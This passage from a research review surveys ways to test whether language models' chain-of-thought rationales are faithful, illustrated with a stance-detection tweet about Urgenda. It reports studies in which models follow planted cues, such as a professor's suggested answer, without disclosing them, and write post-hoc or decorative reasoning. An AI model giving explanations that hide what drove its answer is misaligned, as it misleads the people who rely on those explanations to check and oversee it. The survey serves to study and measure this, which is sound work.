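They also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or type of input, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. A short explanation always leaves out most of a model's computation, so a critic can always find a case where the two diverge. Stance rationales, for example, might be fairly faithful for tweets that name the target and much less so for sarcastic ones.

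Influence and disclosure are the parts of faithfulness that researchers can test most directly, but neither is sufficient. A chain can affect the label yet leave out something else that affected it. If the model reached the label internally and then described how, the chain can also be accurate without having affected the label. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a post-hoc rationale may be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it.

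### Post-hoc reasoning and spurious chains

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides unfaithful chains into two kinds. In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes the steps to justify an answer it has already reached. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. A premise about Urgenda would be post-hoc if the model had already reached "favor" because of the word "exciting". Stance Reasoner's premise that an author is "in favor of truth", followed by the label "none" for the feminist movement, looks more like a spurious chain.

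Two experts labeled over 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. They attributed 58% of the unfaithful chains to spurious reasoning and 42% to post-hoc reasoning. Their judgments also show that correctness and faithfulness are different properties:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

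Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning, so the experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and selective use of evidence. This is the kind of human judgment that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. The experts agreed closely, but that only shows they noticed the same signs. They could still have accepted a well-written post-hoc rationale or rejected a clumsy but faithful one.

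### Changing one fact in the Urgenda chain

An experiment can test whether a rationale influences the model's answer, with no need for anyone to judge the writing. In the Urgenda chain, a researcher could replace "tackles climate change" with "opposes climate policy", delete the conclusion because it names the stance, and have the model choose a label from the tweet and the edited premise.

If the label depends on the content of the premise about Urgenda, it should no longer be "favor". The obvious new label is "against", but "none" would also be reasonable, because someone can oppose a climate policy and still believe that climate change is a real concern.

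*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a general version of this test. The researchers edit an explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different label, then give it to the model in a new session. If *r′* is the edited rationale and *y′* is the label it supports, the score for model *M* and input *x* is

$$F_{edit} = \mathbb{1}\big[M(x, r') = y'\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. A score of 1 counts as faithful.

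Each possible result for the Urgenda tweet has more than one explanation:

| New label | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Against | The premise influences the label | The model follows whatever text is in its prompt |
| None | The premise influences the label | The model is uncertain because the premise conflicts with what it has learned |
| Favor | The premise doesn't influence the label | The model has learned that the edited fact is false and disregards it |

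The last result is the hardest to interpret. If a model relied on detailed background knowledge of Urgenda to choose "favor", that same knowledge could lead it to reject the edited premise. The test would then mark its original rationale as unfaithful even if it was completely faithful.

An invented organization would avoid this problem, because the model would have no stored facts about it. The researcher could put the invented name in the tweet and compare the model's labels under the two premises, that the organization tackles climate change and that it opposes climate policy. If the labels differ, the stated fact influenced them. However, this tests only how the model uses a fact it is given, so it can't show whether the model recalled the right fact about Urgenda.

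A changed label doesn't show that the rationale includes everything that influenced the answer, either. The label might depend on both the edited fact and the positive tone, which the premise doesn't give as a reason.

The same paper has a second faithfulness score, the average of three components. To compare it with the yes-or-no test above, the researchers count the top quarter of rationales in each dataset as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. About 25% therefore pass however good or bad the rationales are, so the score can rank them but can't show how many are faithful.

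### Measuring confidence after each step

Another way to study influence is to follow the model's confidence in its final label as the chain gets longer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, split a finished chain into steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. After each step, they add an instruction to answer on the basis of the reasoning so far, and record the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. For a stance label *y_f* and a prompt *P*, this is

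$$c_i = \frac{p(y_f \mid P, r_1,\dots,r_i)}{\sum_{y} p(y \mid P, r_1,\dots,r_i)}$$

The sum covers only the allowed labels. If the model gives "favor" a probability of 0.45, "against" 0.10, "none" 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 to other words, its confidence in "favor" is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

The table shows two trajectories for the Urgenda tweet. The probabilities are invented.

| Text in the model's context | Flat trajectory | Rising trajectory |
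|---|---|---|
| Tweet and target only | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Adding "Urgenda tackles climate change" | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Adding "The author is excited about its work" | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Adding "The author is in favor" | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row tells us little, because any chain that ends by naming the stance will push the confidence close to 1. In the earlier rows, the flat trajectory suggests that the model's answer was almost fixed as "favor" before it wrote anything. In the rising trajectory, the fact about Urgenda and the sentence about excitement both increased the model's confidence in that label.

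A flat trajectory is consistent with a post-hoc rationale but doesn't prove it. The model may have recalled what Urgenda does while processing the tweet, and then written the same fact down. In that case the chain would have little influence on the answer but would still contain the real reason for it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found chains of thought that steadily raised a model's confidence in an answer suggested by a cue, without mentioning the cue. Rising confidence therefore doesn't prove that a chain discloses what led to the answer, so a chain's influence and its disclosure need separate tests.

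### Cutting the chain short or adding a mistake

Lanham and colleagues developed four tests of faithfulness in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question.

In the *early answering* test, they cut each chain after every sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stops changing early on, the later sentences probably came after the decision. They summarize this with the area over the curve, or AOC. Let *m_n*(*u*) be the share of *n*-sentence chains that give the same answer after a fraction *u* of the chain as after the whole chain, and let *w_n* be the share of chains with that length. In symbols, the measure is

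$$\mathrm{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \big(1 - m_n(u)\big)\,du$$

For example, suppose every chain has three sentences, and the model's answer matches its full-chain answer 40% of the time with no sentences, 60% with one, 80% with two and 100% with all three. The area under a line through these points is 0.7, so the AOC is 0.3. A higher AOC means the answer depends more on the chain.

In the *adding mistakes* test, another model rewrites one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. The Urgenda edit is similar, except that the researcher chooses the fact and prevents the model from writing further steps that could correct the error.

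The other two tests check for reasoning that a reader can't see. In the *filler tokens* test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with a row of dots to see whether extra text alone lets the model do useful hidden computation. In the *paraphrasing* test, they had a model reword the chain. A drop in accuracy would have suggested that the exact wording carried information a human reader would miss.

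Later researchers also use filler tokens to test influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the whole chain with a single "..." and count it as faithful if the answer changes:

$$F_{filler} = \mathbb{1}\big[M(x, \text{“...”}) \neq M(x, r)\big]$$

All these edits are limited because they leave the model's knowledge intact. Deleting "Urgenda tackles climate change" from the chain still lets the model recall that fact when choosing the label, so an unchanged label doesn't show that the model didn't use it.

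### The "disguised accuracy" objection

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. For a dataset *D*, it is

$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{1}\big[M_{\text{no chain}}(x) = M_{\text{chain}}(x)\big]$$

A high *U* counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model apparently didn't need the chain.

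Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three other families of models and found a flaw. Some weak models favored a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question was. They gave the same answer with and without a chain because they would have chosen A anyway. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the choices and measured how often the model still picked the same letter. If $\tilde{x}$ is the question with its choices shuffled, the corrected score is

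$$N = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbb{1}\big[M_{\text{no chain}}(x) = M_{\text{no chain}}(\tilde{x})\big], \qquad U_{norm} = \frac{U}{N}$$

Suppose a strong model and a weak model both have a *U* of 0.90. The weak model picks the same letter after 90% of the shuffles, so its corrected score is 1.0. The strong model follows the correct answer to its new letter and picks the same letter only 30% of the time, so its score is 3.0. (The numbers are invented. The corrected score can exceed 1, so it is useful only for comparing models.)

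The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), while the original score had almost no correlation with it (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may be capturing accuracy rather than faithfulness. A model that can already answer a question gets little help from a chain of thought, whether or not the chain reflects how the model reached its answer.

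Some of the correlation may come from the correction, because a model that gets the answers right will have a lower *N* and therefore a higher score. But the basic objection doesn't depend on the correction. In stance detection, newer models often give the right label without writing any reasoning, so most of their chains would count as unfaithful by this measure, including any that correctly describe how the model reached the label.

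### Planting a cue

Cue injection tests whether a rationale discloses an influence on the answer. Researchers run the model once on the ordinary prompt and once with a cue that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the cued answer and check whether its new chain of thought mentions the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models follow cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They used six kinds of cue, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information that the model shouldn't have had.

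Let *h* be the cue, *y_h* the label it points to, and *I* the set of inputs on which the model switches to *y_h*. The disclosure rate is

$$\text{Disclosure rate} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the chain for } (h, x) \text{ acknowledges } h\big]$$

For stance detection, the cue could be "A Stanford professor thinks the stance is against". Suppose a model labels 150 tweets as something other than "against", and 40 of those labels switch to "against" when the cue is added to the prompt. If 10 of the 40 new chains of thought include the professor's opinion as a reason, the disclosure rate is 10/40 = 25%. The other 110 tweets don't count because there is no sign that the cue affected their labels.

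Some labels may switch by chance, especially at higher temperatures. Running the ordinary prompt twice would show how often that happens.

The test also covers only the factor the researchers planted. A chain that mentions the professor could still leave out the influence of the tweet's dialect or of the name of a political party. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports chains that leave out systematic biases even with naturally worded prompts that contain no cue.

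### Who decides whether the chain discloses the cue?

A person or program has to decide what counts as acknowledging the cue. For example, a chain might begin, "The professor thinks the stance is against. Looking at the tweet itself, the author sounds sarcastic, so the stance is against." It mentions the professor but presents sarcasm as the reason. A keyword search would count this as disclosure, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues would not, because they require the chain to acknowledge that the cue determined or changed the answer.

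*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion paper, tests how much this choice matters. Twelve models had switched to the answer in a cue in 10,276 cases, and Young applied three classifiers to all of them:

| Classifier | Chains classified as faithful |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models on the remaining cases | 82.6% |
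| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the cue was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The highest and lowest rates are 12.9 points apart, although the chains are identical. (Young's separate pattern-matching rates for each kind of cue average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4%, but the 12.9-point gap is between the other two classifiers.)

Most of the disagreement concerns two kinds of cue. When the cue was a suggested answer, the combined method classified 97.3% of chains as faithful and Claude only 53.9%. In 883 of these 2,034 cases, only the combined method classified the chain as faithful, and in just 2 cases only Claude did. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the cases, but two judges who said "faithful" that often would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

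$$\kappa = \frac{p_{observed} - p_{chance}}{1 - p_{chance}} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} = 0.06$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The ranking of the models also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve with the combined method and seventh with Claude. Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. This suggests that disclosure rates from studies with different classifiers aren't comparable, and a ten-point difference between two models in separate papers may not reflect any real difference between them.

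### Is leaving out a cue always unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over millions of numbers, and a few sentences can't include everything that affected the answer. A chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete but still include other real reasons for the answer.

To separate the two possibilities, they sample many chains for the same question. If *n* of the samples switch to the cued answer and *c* of those mention the cue, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains mentions it is

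$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With *n* = 10 and *c* = 2, the score is 0.20 for one chain and 0.78 for five. They argue that a steep rise points to incompleteness, because the model can disclose the cue and sometimes doesn't. If the score stays near zero however many chains they sample, the chains are more likely to be unfaithful.

This is a fair point about what the model can write. It is less reassuring for someone who reads a single chain, which still omits the cue 80% of the time in this example. The same applies to a reader who sees only one of Stance Reasoner's five chains.

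Zaman and Srivastava also study whether a cue can affect the answer *through* a chain that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write about sarcasm, and the sentence about sarcasm might then lead to "against". In its simplest form, causal mediation analysis measures this by taking the chain *r_h* that the model wrote with the cue and placing it after the prompt without the cue:

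$$\text{Indirect effect} = p(y_h \mid x, r_h) - p(y_h \mid x, r)$$

If replacing the ordinary chain with the other one raises the probability of "against" from 0.20 to 0.65, the chain accounts for 0.45 of the effect. It therefore influences the answer rather than merely justifying a decision already made. But a reader still wouldn't learn from it that a professor's opinion prompted the reasoning.

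### Unlearning a step

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of this sort, which use only a model's outputs, measure self-consistency, which is weaker than faithfulness. Self-consistency here means that the model's outputs agree with one another, not the method of voting over several reasoning chains. A self-consistent model could still work internally in a different way from the one its explanations describe.

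Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore change the model instead of the text in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). For each step in a chain, they train a copy of the model until it is much less likely to produce that step. They adjust only a part of each layer that earlier research identified as a store of facts. Then they ask the original model and the altered copy to answer without a chain.

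If *y* is the original answer and *y*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the answer after unlearning step *i*, the two scores are

$$\text{FF-HARD} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{for some } i,\; y^{(i)} \neq y\big], \qquad \text{FF-SOFT}_i = p_M(y) - p_{M^{(i)}}(y)$$

FF-HARD is for a whole chain, and FF-SOFT shows how much each step matters. Suppose the model initially gives "favor" a probability of 0.80 for the Urgenda tweet. After it unlearns "Urgenda tackles climate change", the probability drops to 0.35 and the label changes to "none". That step has an FF-SOFT of 0.45. Unlearning "the author is excited" lowers the probability only to 0.72, for an FF-SOFT of 0.08. FF-HARD is 1 for the chain because one step changed the label, even though the other barely mattered. (These probabilities are invented too.)

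The label could also change because the training damaged the model, so Tutek and colleagues use three controls. Efficacy measures how much less likely the step has become:

$$E_i = \frac{p_M(r_i) - p_{M^{(i)}}(r_i)}{p_M(r_i)}$$

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the altered model answers the same way as before. The researchers also check a sample of the altered models on a broad test of general knowledge.

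An answer can stay the same after unlearning for at least three reasons. The method may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. The share of chains that pass FF-HARD is therefore a lower bound on the share that are faithful.

Unlearning suits some stance rationales better than others. "Urgenda tackles climate change" is a fact a model could store and then unlearn, but "the author is being sarcastic" is an interpretation of one tweet, and it is unclear what unlearning it would remove. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on GPT-5.6 or Claude.

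### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two older measures apply to rationales that consist of words highlighted in the input. DeYoung and colleagues popularized them, and Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train models to score well on them. Let *x* be the text, *r* the highlighted words and *p_y* the model's probability for the label it chose:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_y(x) - p_y(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_y(x) - p_y(r)$$

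Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the highlighted words, and a higher value suggests a more faithful rationale. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, so a lower value is better.

Suppose the rationale for the Urgenda tweet is the single word "@urgenda", and the model gives "favor" a probability of 0.80. Without that word, the probability is 0.30, and with only that word and the target, it is 0.75. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. In this invented case, the model relies heavily on the name and hardly at all on the tweet's excited tone.

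The measures can fail when a text contains the same evidence twice. If the tweet also had the hashtag #ClimateActionNow, removing "@urgenda" might not change the probability, because the hashtag would be enough for the model to give the same answer. Comprehensiveness would then be near zero, even though the model had used the name. The measures assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe but don't endorse.

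Written chains of reasoning further complicate these measures because they contain facts that aren't in the tweet. A researcher could adapt the measures by removing the whole chain, or by removing the tweet and keeping the chain without its conclusion.

### RFEval's counterfactual reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) combines a test of whether the reasoning influences the answer with a check on whether the two agree. In the paper, "stance" means a position on any question, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a legal case. The benchmark contains 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, logic and paper reviews, but it does not include stance detection, where the task is to judge whether a text is for or against a target.

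For each problem, a language model writes reasoning *r′* with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers insert it at the start of the tested model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. They compare the resulting output, *o′*, with the model's ordinary output, *o*, and another language model identifies the position taken in each part.

An output is consistent, written χ = 1, if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all take the same position, or if the model explicitly justifies a change. The inserted reasoning has causal influence, written κ = 1, if the position changes in either the new reasoning or the new answer:

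$$\kappa(o,o') = \mathbb{1}\big[S(r_{new}) \neq S(r) \;\text{ or }\; S(a') \neq S(a)\big]$$

Here *S* is the position, *r* and *a* are the original reasoning and answer, and *r_new* and *a′* are the new ones. The model is faithful on a problem only if it passes all three conditions:

$$RF(o,o') = \mathbb{1}\big[\chi(o)=1,\; \chi(o')=1,\; \kappa(o,o')=1\big]$$

Han and colleagues apply the formula only when the inserted reasoning contradicts the model's original position. If the two agreed, an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the model had used the reasoning.

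In the Urgenda case, the inserted reasoning could be that Urgenda opposes climate policy, so an author who welcomes its success is against the target. The model's original output was a consistent "favor". Three possible continuations would score as follows:

| How the model continues | Consistent? | Influence? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts the false fact and answers "against" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
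| It accepts the false fact but answers "favor" without explanation | No | Yes | No |
| It points out that Urgenda campaigns for climate action and answers "favor" | Yes | No | No |

The second result is a clear failure because the answer contradicts the reasoning. The third is much harder to call unfaithful, because the reasoning identifies the mistake, explains it and returns to the original position. The formula gives both results the same score, so a model with good background knowledge could score worse than one that follows whatever is in its context.

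The test also works best on models whose reasoning researchers can edit. Han and colleagues tried to insert the flawed reasoning into closed models through the conversation, but the models often treated it as if the user had written it.

### Comparing stated and actual support

A chain with several steps can also misrepresent how those steps relate to each other. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure which earlier steps the model actually relies on. They use mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the final label *Y* alone, the two parts are

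$$D_{stated} = I\big(Y;\,\sigma(Y) \mid q\big), \qquad D_{other} = I\big(Y;\,A \setminus \sigma(Y) \mid q, \sigma(Y)\big)$$

where *q* is the problem, *A* is the set of all steps and σ(*Y*) is the set of steps that support the label. The full measure adds the same quantities for every step in the chain. Unfaithfulness is the share of the total that comes from outside the stated support, *D_other*/(*D_stated* + *D_other*).

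Suppose the first step in a chain is that the tweet has a positive tone, the second is that its author supports Urgenda, and the last derives "favor" from that support. If the step about Urgenda provides 0.6 bits of information about the label and the step about tone provides another 0.2, unfaithfulness is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A quarter of the label's dependence on the chain comes from the step about tone, which isn't given as a reason for the label.

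This could reveal a problem that the Urgenda edit would miss, where the stated fact influences the answer but another step does too. However, both quantities hold the problem itself fixed, so they leave out anything the model gets directly from the tweet. If the model had chosen "favor" because of the word "exciting" before writing the chain, both would be close to zero, and their ratio wouldn't show whether the rationale was post-hoc.

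## What do faithfulness tests show on tasks that resemble stance detection?

Most tests of whether reasoning chains are faithful use tasks other than stance detection, but some of these tasks are similar enough to be informative. In commonsense questions, sentiment classification and emotion labeling, the model picks a short answer from a fixed list, and it can often do so without writing anything first. The answer may depend on an inference the text doesn't spell out, and sensible readers can disagree about an author's feelings.

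None of these tasks is a perfect substitute for stance detection. Commonsense questions have one accepted answer and are about the world rather than an author's attitude. Sentiment and emotion tasks concern attitudes but have no target, so a model never has to infer that praise for Jeb Bush suggests opposition to Donald Trump.

### How often does reasoning change the answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested eight models with three kinds of training:

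- Three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, and Llama 8B) learned to follow instructions from examples and human feedback.
- Two reasoning models (Qwen3 32B and QwQ 32B) also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.
- Three distilled models (R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 32B, and R1-Distill-Llama 8B) learned by imitating the chains and answers of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

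The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts), MuSR (multistep reasoning), LSAT (analytical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers compared each model's answers before and after its chain of thought. On average, the instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases, the reasoning models in 24% and the distilled models in 65%.

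The reasoning models rarely changed their answers, but their changes corrected mistakes more often than the instruction-tuned models' changes did. The distilled models started out much less certain. They changed their answers often, perhaps partly because they learned from examples that reason first and so do poorly when they have to answer immediately. The instruction-tuned models often reached similar final accuracy while depending much less on the chain of thought.

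An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain was post-hoc, because the model could have considered an alternative and returned to its first choice. The instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat over the chain, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. Qwen3 showed a similar pattern, while QwQ's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

The distilled models' confidence clearly rose, often with a sharp jump at the last step. The researchers take this as a sign that the models needed the whole chain. But the last step may state the answer, which would produce the same jump.

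### Influence without disclosure, and the reverse

The same study planted two kinds of cue: an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and a block of metadata containing an answer. It used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the cue.

The researchers expected confidence to stay flat when a chain left out the cue, because the cue would already have settled the answer. Confidence did stay flat in the reasoning models. In two of the distilled models, however, confidence in the cued answer often rose step by step through a chain that never mentioned the cue. These chains influenced the answer but did not show that it came from the cue.

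The opposite also happened on GPQA, where QwQ sometimes acknowledged the cue in chains that had little influence on its answer. In those cases, its confidence in the cued answer was high from the start and barely changed.

Whether confidence rose seems to have depended more on the type of model than on acknowledgment, since the distilled models' confidence trajectories looked similar with and without it.

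### Removing sentences from a sentiment rationale

Sentiment classification is the closest of these tasks to stance detection in form. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. Each model wrote a reasoning chain and an answer. The researchers then asked for the answer again, both with each sentence of the chain deleted in turn and with each sentence alone. The review stayed in the prompt throughout.

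Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer on their own. The combined score is

$$\mathrm{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

Suppose a chain has four sentences. If removing one of them changes the answer and two are enough on their own, necessity is 0.25, sufficiency is 0.50, and the score is 0.125. A score near zero means no particular sentence matters much.

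The table gives the results for some of the models on movie reviews.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning mode | 7.2% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 35.6% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% |
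| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% |

For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences of reasoning about the word "slow", the critical tone and the reviewer's dissatisfaction. Removing any one sentence did not change the answer, "negative", and any one sentence alone was enough to produce it. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning chains decorative.

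The low necessity scores show that individual sentences rarely mattered, but not that the model ignored the chain. If two sentences each support "negative", removing either one leaves the other. The researchers reply that GPT-5.4's score would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider implausible. But if necessity is at most 1/*k* for *k* routes, as their inequality states, a score of 0.1% allows *at most* 1,000 routes, and two would be enough. The model can also still classify the review directly.

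Missing or unreadable output that the scoring program counted as a changed answer would explain the high necessity scores better than careful reasoning would. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match the original answer about half the time, but according to the table, o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time, even when given the review and one of its own supporting sentences. Shuffling the sentences also changed 91% of its answers, which the same fault would explain.

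The paper documents one such error on another task. A fault in the program that extracted news categories had put Claude's necessity at 73%, and fixing it lowered the figure to 3.5%. MiniMax and Kimi also scored close to 0% on the movie reviews when asked for a one-word answer. The researchers tried three prompt formats and concluded that these models can't answer without reasoning. But guessing between two options should still get about half the reviews right, so the scores are hard to explain if the program could read the models' answers.

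Unreadable output would raise measured necessity and lower measured sufficiency, so it can't explain the results for models like GPT-5.4. This makes it fairly safe to conclude that many general-purpose models depend little on any one sentence, but o4-mini may not be a real exception.

On CommonsenseQA, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used, necessity was 6.3% for Claude and 3.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures are consistent with the mostly flat trajectories of the instruction-tuned models.

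### Conflicting evidence and harder questions

Tweets often lack the single clear signal that many movie reviews contain. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 artificial reviews with a single cue word and 100 with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Necessity was higher for the conflicting reviews than for the single-cue ones, rising from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS 120B. Chains may therefore matter more for a tweet that praises a politician's goals but mocks the politician than for one that is openly hostile.

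Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested difficulty more broadly. They took reasoning of at least three steps that had led a model to a correct answer, inserted an error into one step, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

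| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without inserted errors was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three datasets, so the chain had more influence where the model was less competent. The clearest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options. Gemma followed the inserted error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, an easy subject for it, and in 53.7% of cases in "global facts", the hardest subject. Across all the Gemma experiments, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the statistical model explained, and the type of error for 0.8%.

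On MMLU, rationales that confidently stated a wrong answer misled Gemma 31.0% of the time, while those that contradicted a fact did so only 8.5% of the time. On BIG-Bench Hard, the rates were 43.8% and 32.4%. In stance detection, a sentence that names the stance may therefore influence the label more than a false background fact does, especially when the tweet is easy to classify.

Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks are particularly close to stance detection. Gemma followed the error in 16.2% of cases on a sarcasm task, 33.6% on ambiguous pronouns and 72.3% on judgments about causes. These figures are uncertain because the program sometimes misread answers that were words or option letters. Two people checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the program had counted as following the error, and found that the model had ignored it in 40% of them. In a random sample, they found that the model followed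 the error 24% of the time, compared with the program's 44%. Their rate was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for school mathematics, so the trend remains.

Stance Reasoner's chains contain only a premise and a conclusion, so they are too short for this experiment. Jia and Mu also note that they measured only whether the chain constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

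### Why do distilled models look so different?

Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning. Apart from o4-mini, their main examples are two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues classify the 32B version as distilled rather than trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen3 and QwQ, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues do classify as trained by reinforcement learning, changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned models. In both studies, the 32B distilled model depends on its chain of thought more than most models do, but these results don't show that reinforcement learning is the reason.

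Jia and Mu's results seem to contradict this, since their distilled model was the least likely to follow an error. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different parts of the output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill first writes a long section of thinking and then a shorter set of steps for the user. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the thinking, while Jia and Mu put errors in the steps after it. The model had probably worked out the answer by then, so its thinking could be influential even if its later explanation is largely post-hoc.

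When someone uses a reasoning model to detect stance, the explanation they read may not be the text that affected the label.

### Reasonable chains on emotions and morality

Emotion and morality tasks, unlike commonsense questions, involve texts that people can interpret differently. Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested six models on 100 online comments labeled for emotions and 100 labeled for moral values, where a comment can have several labels. They compared prompts whose solved examples gave only the labels with prompts whose examples also included reasoning written by an expert.

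Reasoning helped the smallest model a lot on the emotion task but did little for the larger ones, and it brought no improvement on the morality task. To find out why, the researchers gave each example in the prompt a randomly chosen label and piece of reasoning. When larger models such as Llama 3 70B saw the proper examples, their labels were closer to the ones they gave with the scrambled examples than to the human annotators' labels. The models apparently recognized the type of task and then relied on their existing tendencies.

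People nevertheless found the chains convincing. Two experts judged whether each chain was a relevant and plausible reading of the comment, and whether the labels followed from it:

| Model and prompt | Task | Reasonable chain | Labels follow from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Morality | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | Emotions | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | Morality | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3 70B | Emotions | 90% | 98% |
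| GPT-4o mini, scrambled examples | Morality | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini, scrambled examples | Emotions | 89% | 94% |

The models routinely missed sarcasm, but their literal readings were coherent enough to count as reasonable. Someone checking stance rationales by hand could therefore accept one that is relevant, well written and consistent with its label but based on a misreading of the author.

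The experiment changed the examples in the prompt, not the chain the model wrote, so it doesn't measure the chain's influence on the label. Its result and Stance Reasoner's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In Stance Reasoner, better-chosen examples raised the score by about four points, but Taranukhin and colleagues compared two sensible sets of examples on an older model, and each tweet had a single label.

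### Recalling facts that suit the answer

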